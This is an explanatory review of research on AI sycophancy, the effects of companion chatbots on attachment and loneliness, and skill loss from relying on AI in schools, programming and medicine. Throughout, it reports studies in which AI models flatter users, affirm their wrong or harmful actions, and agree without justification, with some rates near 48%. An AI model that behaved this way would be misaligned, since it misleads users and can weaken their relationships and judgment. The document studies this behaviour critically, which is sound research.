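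Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily reduce unjustified agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The request did not mention agreement, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". They then trained a small model on each set of instructions, and another on instructions that favoured the opposite value. Unjustified agreement averaged 39.9% in the models trained towards the values and 36.9% in those trained away from them. The researchers had chosen values likely to increase it, and when they picked values at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it.

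### How sycophantic are recent models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models from several companies on 3,298 messages written to invite unjustified agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some Claude models were close to zero, so very low rates are possible, at least on this test. But the measure doesn't penalise a model for challenging users who are right, so a low rate doesn't prove good judgment. The messages were also more provocative than everyday messages, and the newest models in the study, Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had successors by December 2026.

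On average, the models agreed without justification in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

An assistant can also become more agreeable when it knows something about the user. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, unjustified agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The profiles were invented and matched the messages closely, whereas a real assistant's memory is patchier. OpenAI had reported in 2025 that memory sometimes made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. This effect requires no further training, so a developer who tests an assistant only with anonymous questions could underestimate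 how much it will agree with regular users.

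## How do people fare after weeks of agreeable or companionable AI?

In randomised trials lasting three or four weeks, people became more attached to a friendly AI than to a distant one, and people who used a flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their human company. Average well-being hardly differed. Year-long surveys link companionship with chatbots to loneliness, but lonely people are also more likely to turn to chatbots.

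In most of these trials, researchers set the AI's behaviour themselves by giving it instructions or altering its internal activity. The trials therefore test whether the behaviour changes people and leaves them worse off, not whether training on approval produces it.

### Flattery after a quarrel

People who discuss a quarrel with an AI become more convinced they were right if the AI takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues showed this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, published in *Science* in March 2026 as *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

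In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or to one instructed to treat them as the opposite. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. The dilemmas came from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

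The table shows how people who received flattery differed from people who received disapproval, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | 1.04 higher | 0.49 lower |
| First imagined dilemma (804 people) | 2.04 higher | 1.45 lower |
| Second imagined dilemma (801 people) | 1.53 higher | 1.03 lower |

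Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve matters, or changing one's behaviour. People also wrote a letter to the other person in the imagined dilemma. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after a disapproving reply, but in 50% after a flattering one.

Flattery raised people's trust in the AI by 6% to 9%, and they said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Being wary of AI gave little protection. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted it more than participants who thought an AI had written it, but flattery swayed both groups about equally.

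It is less clear how much of the effect comes from flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering AI with one that disapproved of the user, so flattery may have made people less willing to apologise, but criticism may also have made them more willing. They had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral AI. In a separate check with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that disapproval accounts for part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found, although blame is not the same as willingness to apologise.

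We also can't tell from the live chat who should have apologised, because the disapproving AI took the other side whatever had happened. Nobody checked whether participants later made up with the other person.

### How often do assistants take the user's side?

The paper's summary states that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. The 49 appears to mean percentage points, not per cent, because it matches the average of three results:

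- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved of the asker's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48 points higher on average.
- On 2,000 forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The human rate was zero, because Cheng and colleagues had picked posts with that verdict. No percentage increase over zero is possible, so this figure has to be in points.
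- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, the models approved 47% of the time. The paper gives no human rate for these.

On general advice, the models' rate is 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%, which puts it at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. An increase of 48% over the human rate would put it at about 58%.

These rates leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. On general advice, the typical model gave clear replies to only 885 of the 3,027 requests. In the 2025 version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues counted every reply. By that count, two of the models explicitly approved less often than people did, but the others still approved more often. The human replies came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columns, which may be harsher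 than a friend's reply.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues studied how flattery from AI affects people's closest relationships. Their five studies, with 3,075 people, used versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how they responded to the user's views. The flattering version agreed with the user. The neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second pass removed any leftover praise. Some studies added a challenging version that argued with the user.

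In the first study, 228 people rated practical advice as equally important from an AI or from someone close to them, but they wanted understanding and encouragement much more from the person. In the next study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the flattering or the neutral AI. They found the two equally informative, but the flattering one gave them more of the understanding and encouragement that people normally want from a friend.

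In the third study, 592 people talked to one of these two versions about a problem and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who talked to the flattering version expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. The differences were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary). With a difference of 0.2, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group about 56% of the time.

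The fourth study lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,400 people to the flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and analysed results from 1,364 of them. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, so that agreement could do harm.

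| Outcome after three weeks | Flattering AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Willingness to admit that one might be wrong | No significant difference |
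| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference |

By the end, people who used the flattering AI were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They also felt almost as well understood by it as by people, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral AI. Ibrahim and colleagues think this narrower gap partly explains the drop in social satisfaction, because friends seem less special when a machine provides the same feeling without any effort. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the experiment didn't randomly assign how well understood people felt.

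The drop in satisfaction is the result most relevant to later welfare, but it is modest. People in both groups were still fairly satisfied, and they saw others just as much. Of the study's four main outcomes, only the preference for advice from the AI changed. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the drop needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

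Finally, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than people who chose another version to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick an AI's style may therefore not protect them from flattery.

### Liking an AI and wanting it

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. People usually want what they enjoy, but someone may also keep checking a phone that no longer gives them much pleasure. A rating given after a conversation mostly records liking, and the number of times someone comes back is closer to a measure of wanting. A developer could track both and still not know whether the user is better off.

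In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured liking and wanting over a month. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that made it behave as if it wanted a relationship with the user, joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, and showing interest in the user's life. They made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern.

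The experiment involved 3,534 British adults. Of these, 2,028 talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics, and gave some of the models access to earlier conversations. This access made little difference to most results.

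In the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the distant ones rose by 0.19. A developer who compared the versions after only one conversation, as is usual in preference training, would have overestimated the later gap almost threefold. People found both equally helpful throughout.

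Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It was 6 points higher with friendly versions and grew over the month in every group, slightly faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People who had used a friendly version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

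Participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it once. This behaviour adds to the questionnaire evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show that friendliness caused the attachment. People were also fairly likely to say goodbye to the coldest version, and the overall difference between friendly and distant versions was not significant.

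Growing attachment to an AI is not necessarily a bad sign. Kirk and colleagues point out that novelty also fades in good friendships while attachment deepens. But good friendships bring lasting benefits, and the researchers found no such benefits from using the AI. People's sense that the AI understood them also declined over the month, fastest with the friendlier versions.

The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being into an emotional health score, and questionnaires on loneliness and social ties into a social health score. After a month, people who used the friendly and distant versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and neither difference was significant. Friendly versions put people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over time.

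The topic of conversation mattered more than the AI's friendliness. After a month, people who talked about their feelings had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who talked about politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics were doing better and those who discussed their feelings were doing about the same. This suggests that people who discussed their feelings missed a benefit they could have had from other conversations, but were not actively harmed. The comparison with people who had one conversation is only suggestive, however, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

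Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, halfway between the model's normal behaviour and the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models and found that those released in 2025 were typically a little less warm than this peak. A developer who follows users' ratings would therefore stop short of the warmest version, but may settle near the point where people become most attached.

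### Advice that people follow

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people act on an AI's advice. Most of the 2,302 participants, all in the United Kingdom, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about their hobbies and received suggestions about them. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

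People did not seem more careful when more was at stake. Over 60% followed advice even when doing so was costly or hard to reverse. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The advice made no lasting difference to average well-being. Immediately after discussing a problem, people felt slightly worse than the control group, perhaps because they had been thinking about it, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who had not. This was equally true for advice about hobbies, so it may only mean that motivated people both act on advice and feel better.

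Between 6% and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety. The rate was about the same in the control group, who had talked about hobbies, so these people would probably have got worse without the AI's advice.

The trial tested mostly sound advice. An automatic filter removed potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, although these made up only 0.09% of the model's messages. Without the filter, 22 people would have seen at least one. The result is reassuring about ordinary advice from one conversation, but it provides little evidence about the effects of bad advice or of consulting an AI every day. It also gives reason to worry about bad advice, because most people would probably act on it.

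### Does a chatbot make people less lonely?

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists five studies suggesting that AI companions can reduce loneliness, offer emotional support or help people feel heard. These benefits are plausible, since a chatbot is always available and many users find it easier to confide in than a person.

The benefits of short chats with a chatbot may not last. Li, Folk and colleagues had people text either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen stranger every day. According to Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, people who texted a stranger became less lonely over time, while those who texted the chatbot did not. Short chats with a chatbot do bring immediate benefits, according to the part of the paper's abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking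 to a Chatbot*. A lonely person who texts a chatbot instead of a stranger may therefore end up lonelier than if they had texted the stranger, though someone with nobody to text may lose nothing.

A fall in loneliness is also hard to interpret without a comparison group. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain the change.

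Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. In the first version of their paper, they reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, after adjusting for how long people spent with the chatbot. But voice users spent more time with it, so this adjustment compared people who were no longer alike. In a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, they report no significant effects of any assigned condition.

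People who chose to use the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Heavy use might have caused this, or people whose lives were getting worse might have talked to the chatbot more. We can't tell which from the random assignment, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use.

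### A year of companionship

Following people for longer can show whether chatbot use or loneliness tends to change first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2026, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question.

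On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Only the less reliable measure supports the claim that chatbots make people lonely, so the evidence is stronger that loneliness leads people to chatbots. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that the researchers also tracked events such as breakups and moves to keep them from distorting the results. The researchers describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

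Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, including friends, therapists and romantic partners. They reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively by then spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but the effect was tiny. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each standard deviation of in-person time went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being. All three measurements came from the same follow-up survey, so people with low well-being may have withdrawn from others first and then turned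 to chatbots. Intensity of chatbot use a year earlier did not directly predict well-being once the researchers accounted for later use.

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery did not reduce the time people spent with others. AI might take longer than three weeks to displace that time, or might do so only when people use it as a companion and not as an adviser. People who are already isolated might also account for the pattern in the survey.

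### Which users are most at risk?

The purpose of use seems to matter more than the amount. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI, found that heavier use overall went with higher well-being. But people who mainly wanted companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used chatbots intensively or shared a lot about themselves. The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

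Only 12% of these users named companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Asking users why they used a chatbot would therefore miss many who had come to treat it as a companion.

In the 2025 version of the paper, people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and had lower well-being, but the researchers found no evidence that this use made the disadvantage larger or smaller. This is a weaker claim than the Stanford article's suggestion that people with few friends fare worst. All these findings come from one survey at one time, and low well-being may be why people started using chatbots for companionship. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that people who seek out companion chatbots often mention loneliness as a reason.

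In the randomised experiments, the effects of flattery extended beyond people who might seem vulnerable. Ibrahim and colleagues found no larger effects among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues found an effect across personalities and demographic groups, though flattery swayed people more if they thought of the adviser as objective. This is concerning because participants described the flattering and disapproving AIs as unbiased about equally often.

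Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more over the month while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependence. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a distant one, about one more showed this pattern. For every 11 people who discussed their feelings with a friendly version instead of politics with a distant one, about one more did. The pattern shows only whether people's ratings rose or fell and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

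The same AI might also help some people and harm others. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reports interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions. The researchers concluded that the companions intensified whatever emotional state a user already had, which helped some users and harmed others. Interviews with 30 volunteers cannot show how common each result is. But if the pattern is real, the gains and losses could cancel out, and a trial that compared averages would then find no effect.

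### What the null results rule out

Several of these trials found no effect on average well-being, which counts against the claim that a few weeks with a friendly AI noticeably damages most people's mental health. Kirk and colleagues compared a friendly AI with a distant one over a month. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so an average harm much larger than that is unlikely, at least in this comparison.

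The results do not rule out serious harm to a small share of users. Suppose a friendly AI lowers the emotional health of 5% of its users by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. The average would fall by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 standard deviations, which is well within the interval. An AI with 100 million users would harm 5 million of them without the trial detecting it. Luettgau and colleagues looked directly for harm to individuals from a single conversation and found none, but nobody has done the same for people who rely on an AI as heavily as Hailey, the anxious patient described earlier.

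Harm might also build up slowly. If emotional health fell by 0.01 standard deviations a week, the loss would be 0.04 after four weeks, too small for the trial to detect, but 0.52 after a year. Nobody knows whether effects grow like this. There is reason to doubt that they would keep growing at the same rate, because the shift towards asking a flattering AI for advice appeared early in the three-week trial and then persisted, and the appeal of friendly versions faded over a month.

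Participants also spent little time with the AI. Those in the month-long trial talked to it for about 100 to 200 minutes in total, and those in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged about five minutes a day. Some people spend as long with an AI companion in a single evening as these participants did in a whole trial. Heavier use is hard to study because researchers cannot ethically and knowingly push vulnerable people towards dependence.

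What the trials compared matters as well:

| What people used | What researchers compared it with | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI for four weeks (Kirk and colleagues) | Distant AI | None in emotional or social health |
| Flattering AI for three weeks (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Neutral AI | Slightly lower social satisfaction, none in emotional well-being |
| One conversation about a problem (Luettgau and colleagues) | One conversation about hobbies | None in well-being |
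| Supportive chatbot every day (Li and colleagues) | Texting a stranger every day | Less loneliness only with the stranger |

The top three rows compare one use of AI with another, so they can't show whether people would be better off without AI. If both uses harmed or helped people equally, these comparisons would show no difference.

The null results also count against treating approval as a sign of benefit. People found the friendly AI more engaging, and most preferred the flattering one, but neither came with a measurable gain in well-being. User ratings are therefore a poor guide for a developer choosing between two versions, even if the preferred version does no harm. The models in these trials, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, were well behind the best available by December 2026. Newer assistants can be less sycophantic, but they may remember more about their users and talk to them more convincingly,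 so these effects could now be larger or smaller.

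## Does getting answers from AI weaken people's own skills?

People who get complete answers from an AI tend to do worse when they have to work alone right after than people who never had the AI. Experiments with school students, programmers and online volunteers all found this. The loss seems smaller when the AI gives hints or when people use it to understand the work. It is less clear whether experienced professionals lose skills they already have, and two studies of doctors had conflicting results.

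The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes skilled. Most of the experiments concern people who are still learning.

### Mathematics lessons with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two chatbots on nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems and then took an exam, without help, on very similar problems.

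The school had randomly assigned students to the roughly 50 classes that took part. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, or a tutor version of it. The tutor's instructions included the correct solutions, common mistakes, and a direction to give hints instead of answers.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
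|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot lowered exam scores by 5.4 percentage points, which is 17% of what students scored without AI. Students who used it may have learned something, but less than they would have from their books. The tutor version prevented this harm but did not raise exam scores.

When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. But its users did not lose significantly more on exam problems where its practice answers had been less reliable. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that the harm came mainly from students using the chatbot as a crutch. The tutor version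 gave hints and had the correct solutions, so the trial can't show how much each helped.

### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning at work by asking 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

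The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all of them finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them alone, which probably taught them this skill. Average scores were lower with AI at every level of experience, so experience did not seem to protect people. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years.

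The way people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot:

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
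| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took 2.5 minutes longer than those who handed everything to it, and scored 26 points higher. But these groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may already have been more eager to learn.

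### Giving up sooner

AI may also make people less willing to keep trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three online experiments with 1,222 Americans. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and about half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the AI already had the solutions, so a participant could simply type "answer?". The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

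| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: had AI earlier | Solved alone: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first study | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second study | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first study probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but anyone with AI could solve 3 by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which probably left more weak students in the AI group. The second study based exclusions on a short test that everyone first took without AI. The gap in problems solved was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first study, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The evidence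 that AI makes people give up is therefore less consistent than the evidence that they solve fewer problems.

In the second study, 61% of the people given AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of problems on their own, compared with 76% for people who had asked it for hints or clarification. But people who had the AI and said they had not used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Both groups had worked without AI help, so they probably differed in ability or motivation, even though their scores on the first test were similar. Similar differences may partly explain why people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

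Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's idea of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Each session lasted only about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the effect fades within hours or builds up with daily use. A trial by Barcaui, cited in *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), provides some evidence of a longer-lasting effect. Students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered significantly less 45 days later than students who had studied without it.

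### When AI help improves learning

AI can also teach people things they would not have learned alone. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people who studied mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, with help written by human tutors, or with no help. Learning gains averaged 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with none. Gains did not differ significantly between ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help.

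This is consistent with the Turkish result. The comparison group in this experiment had no help, whereas the Turkish students without AI had their books and notes. AI help may be much better than no help but no better than a good textbook.

Restrictions on what the AI may do seem to matter. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes AI mentoring for disadvantaged students that focused on strategy and reflection and was not allowed to give answers. The mentoring appeared to help students manage their own learning. A more capable model may not be enough by itself. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT's older GPT-3.5 model and those who used GPT-4.

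### Do people notice that they have learned less?

The Turkish students who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. Those who used the tutor version thought they had done significantly better, although they had not. A developer who relied on students' opinions would have missed the plain chatbot's harm and wrongly concluded that the tutor version improved exam results.

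Reduced effort may be part of the explanation. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that tasks feel shorter with AI than they really are, because they take less effort. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) adds that workers may not notice they are handing over their thinking to AI.

People can sometimes tell how much they have learned. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who worked without AI correctly said they had learned more than those who used it. Both groups enjoyed the task, so asking people about their learning might reveal a difference that asking about their satisfaction would miss.

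### Doctors who already have the skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The researchers compared procedures done without the AI after its introduction with procedures from the three months before.

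Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 procedures after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall may have had other causes. The patients before and after differed, and although the researchers adjusted for several of the differences, others may remain. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly, and the doctors found about as many advanced growths as before.

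Okumura and colleagues found a more reassuring result at a single centre in Japan. They followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had previously found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving when working without AI, and the others showed no significant change. The Polish doctors' average was above 25% before they had AI, so the Japanese result suggests they should have improved rather than declined. But an editorial on the Japanese study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the doctors were not beginners and that the research team included developers of the AI. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI.

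Ehsan and colleagues (2026) studied cancer specialists for a year. As Caosun and Aral describe the study, AI made the specialists more productive at first, but their expert judgment gradually dulled, which Ehsan and colleagues called "intuition rust". A clinic that checked only the early results would have considered the AI a success.

### Hints or answers?

Whether hints or full answers help a student more can depend on how far ahead one looks. Suppose, as an invented example, that a student attempts one task in each of ten sessions with an AI assistant. With full answers, the student finishes all ten tasks but learns nothing. With hints, the student finishes only eight, but the chance of doing such a task alone rises by 3 percentage points each session, for a total of 30 points after ten sessions.

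Hints therefore cost two tasks now and gain 0.3 of a task each time the student later works alone.

| Later tasks done alone | Extra tasks completed later | Overall gain from hints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| 7 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| 20 | 6 | +4 |

Hints become the better choice from the seventh task the student does alone. If the student later has the assistant for nine tasks out of ten, that takes about 70 tasks. If the assistant is always available, full answers remain the better choice. A student who rates each session by whether the task got done will prefer full answers, and training on those ratings would favour them too.

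The trade-off may be milder in reality. In the Turkish trial, students who used the tutor version did better in both practice and the exam than those who used the plain chatbot, partly because the plain chatbot was so often wrong. With an assistant that always gave correct answers, students would have done better in practice than with hints. Students may also forget some of what they learn before they need it, which would make hints less valuable.

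### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral use a mathematical model to study the same trade-off at work. They call a worker's skill S, set here so that a fully skilled worker without AI produces 1. The share of work done with AI is u. In the simplest case, where AI helps skilled and unskilled workers equally,

output = S + αu − γu²

Here α is how much the AI contributes regardless of who is using it. The last term is there because people hand over the easiest tasks first, so each further task brings a smaller gain. Skill then changes according to

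dS/dt = κ(1 − u − S)

so it moves towards 1 − u at a speed set by κ. Someone who uses AI for half of their work eventually ends up with half of their potential skill.

Suppose α and γ are both 1, κ is 0.3 a year, and a manager values output 10% less for each year of delay. The manager's best choice is to have the worker use AI for 12.5% of the work. Output immediately rises from 1 to 1.109. But skill slowly falls to 0.875, and output falls with it. After about seven years output drops below its original level, and it ends at 0.984.

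The manager can foresee all this and still choose AI, because at that discount rate the early gains outweigh the later losses. But a worker who discounts the future by only 4% a year would choose to use AI for about 6% of the work, and is worse off under the manager's plan than with no AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap, which arises when the person who decides how much AI to use doesn't suffer all the harm from the lost skill. Warning managers about skill loss would not remove the trap, because the manager in the model already expects that loss.

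Inequality can also widen in the model. If AI helps less skilled workers more, they use it more, lose skill and depend on it further, while skilled workers keep practising. In one of the paper's examples, workers who start with less than about a third of their potential skill end up with none, while those who start with more reach their full potential.

Caosun and Aral assume that using AI always reduces skill compared with practising, so their model cannot describe a good AI tutor. It also leaves out new skills that people may gain, such as judging AI output. They suggest, as illustrations rather than measured findings, that junior financial analysts who use AI for drafting may be in the trap and that experienced doctors who use diagnostic AI may not be.

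### What if the AI is always available?

Losing a skill may do no harm if people no longer need it, as with navigating by the stars. This can also happen in Caosun and Aral's model. If α is 3 in the example above, the worker hands everything over to the AI and loses all skill, but output doubles. The experiments measured what people could do after researchers took the AI away, and many people will rarely have to do without it.

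One reply is that AI is sometimes unavailable, as in an exam or during an outage. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. In a review of 44 trials cited by Zhou, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If AI raises the detection rate by those 8 percentage points when doctors have it, but having used it lowers their rate by 6 points when they work without it, a clinic finds adenomas in more patients overall as long as it uses AI in more than 43% of procedures. The true gain from AI could be smaller, since Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some doctors in the comparison groups may already have lost skill through using it. If that lost skill accounted for 6 of the 8 points, the clinic would need to use AI in more than 75% of procedures.

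An average can also hide rare but serious failures. Bastani and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which recommended that pilots use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed. Pilots rarely need that skill, but it matters a great deal when they do. Lost skill may also be slow to return. In the model by Caosun and Aral, a worker who stops using AI takes about 2.3 years to regain half of what they lost.

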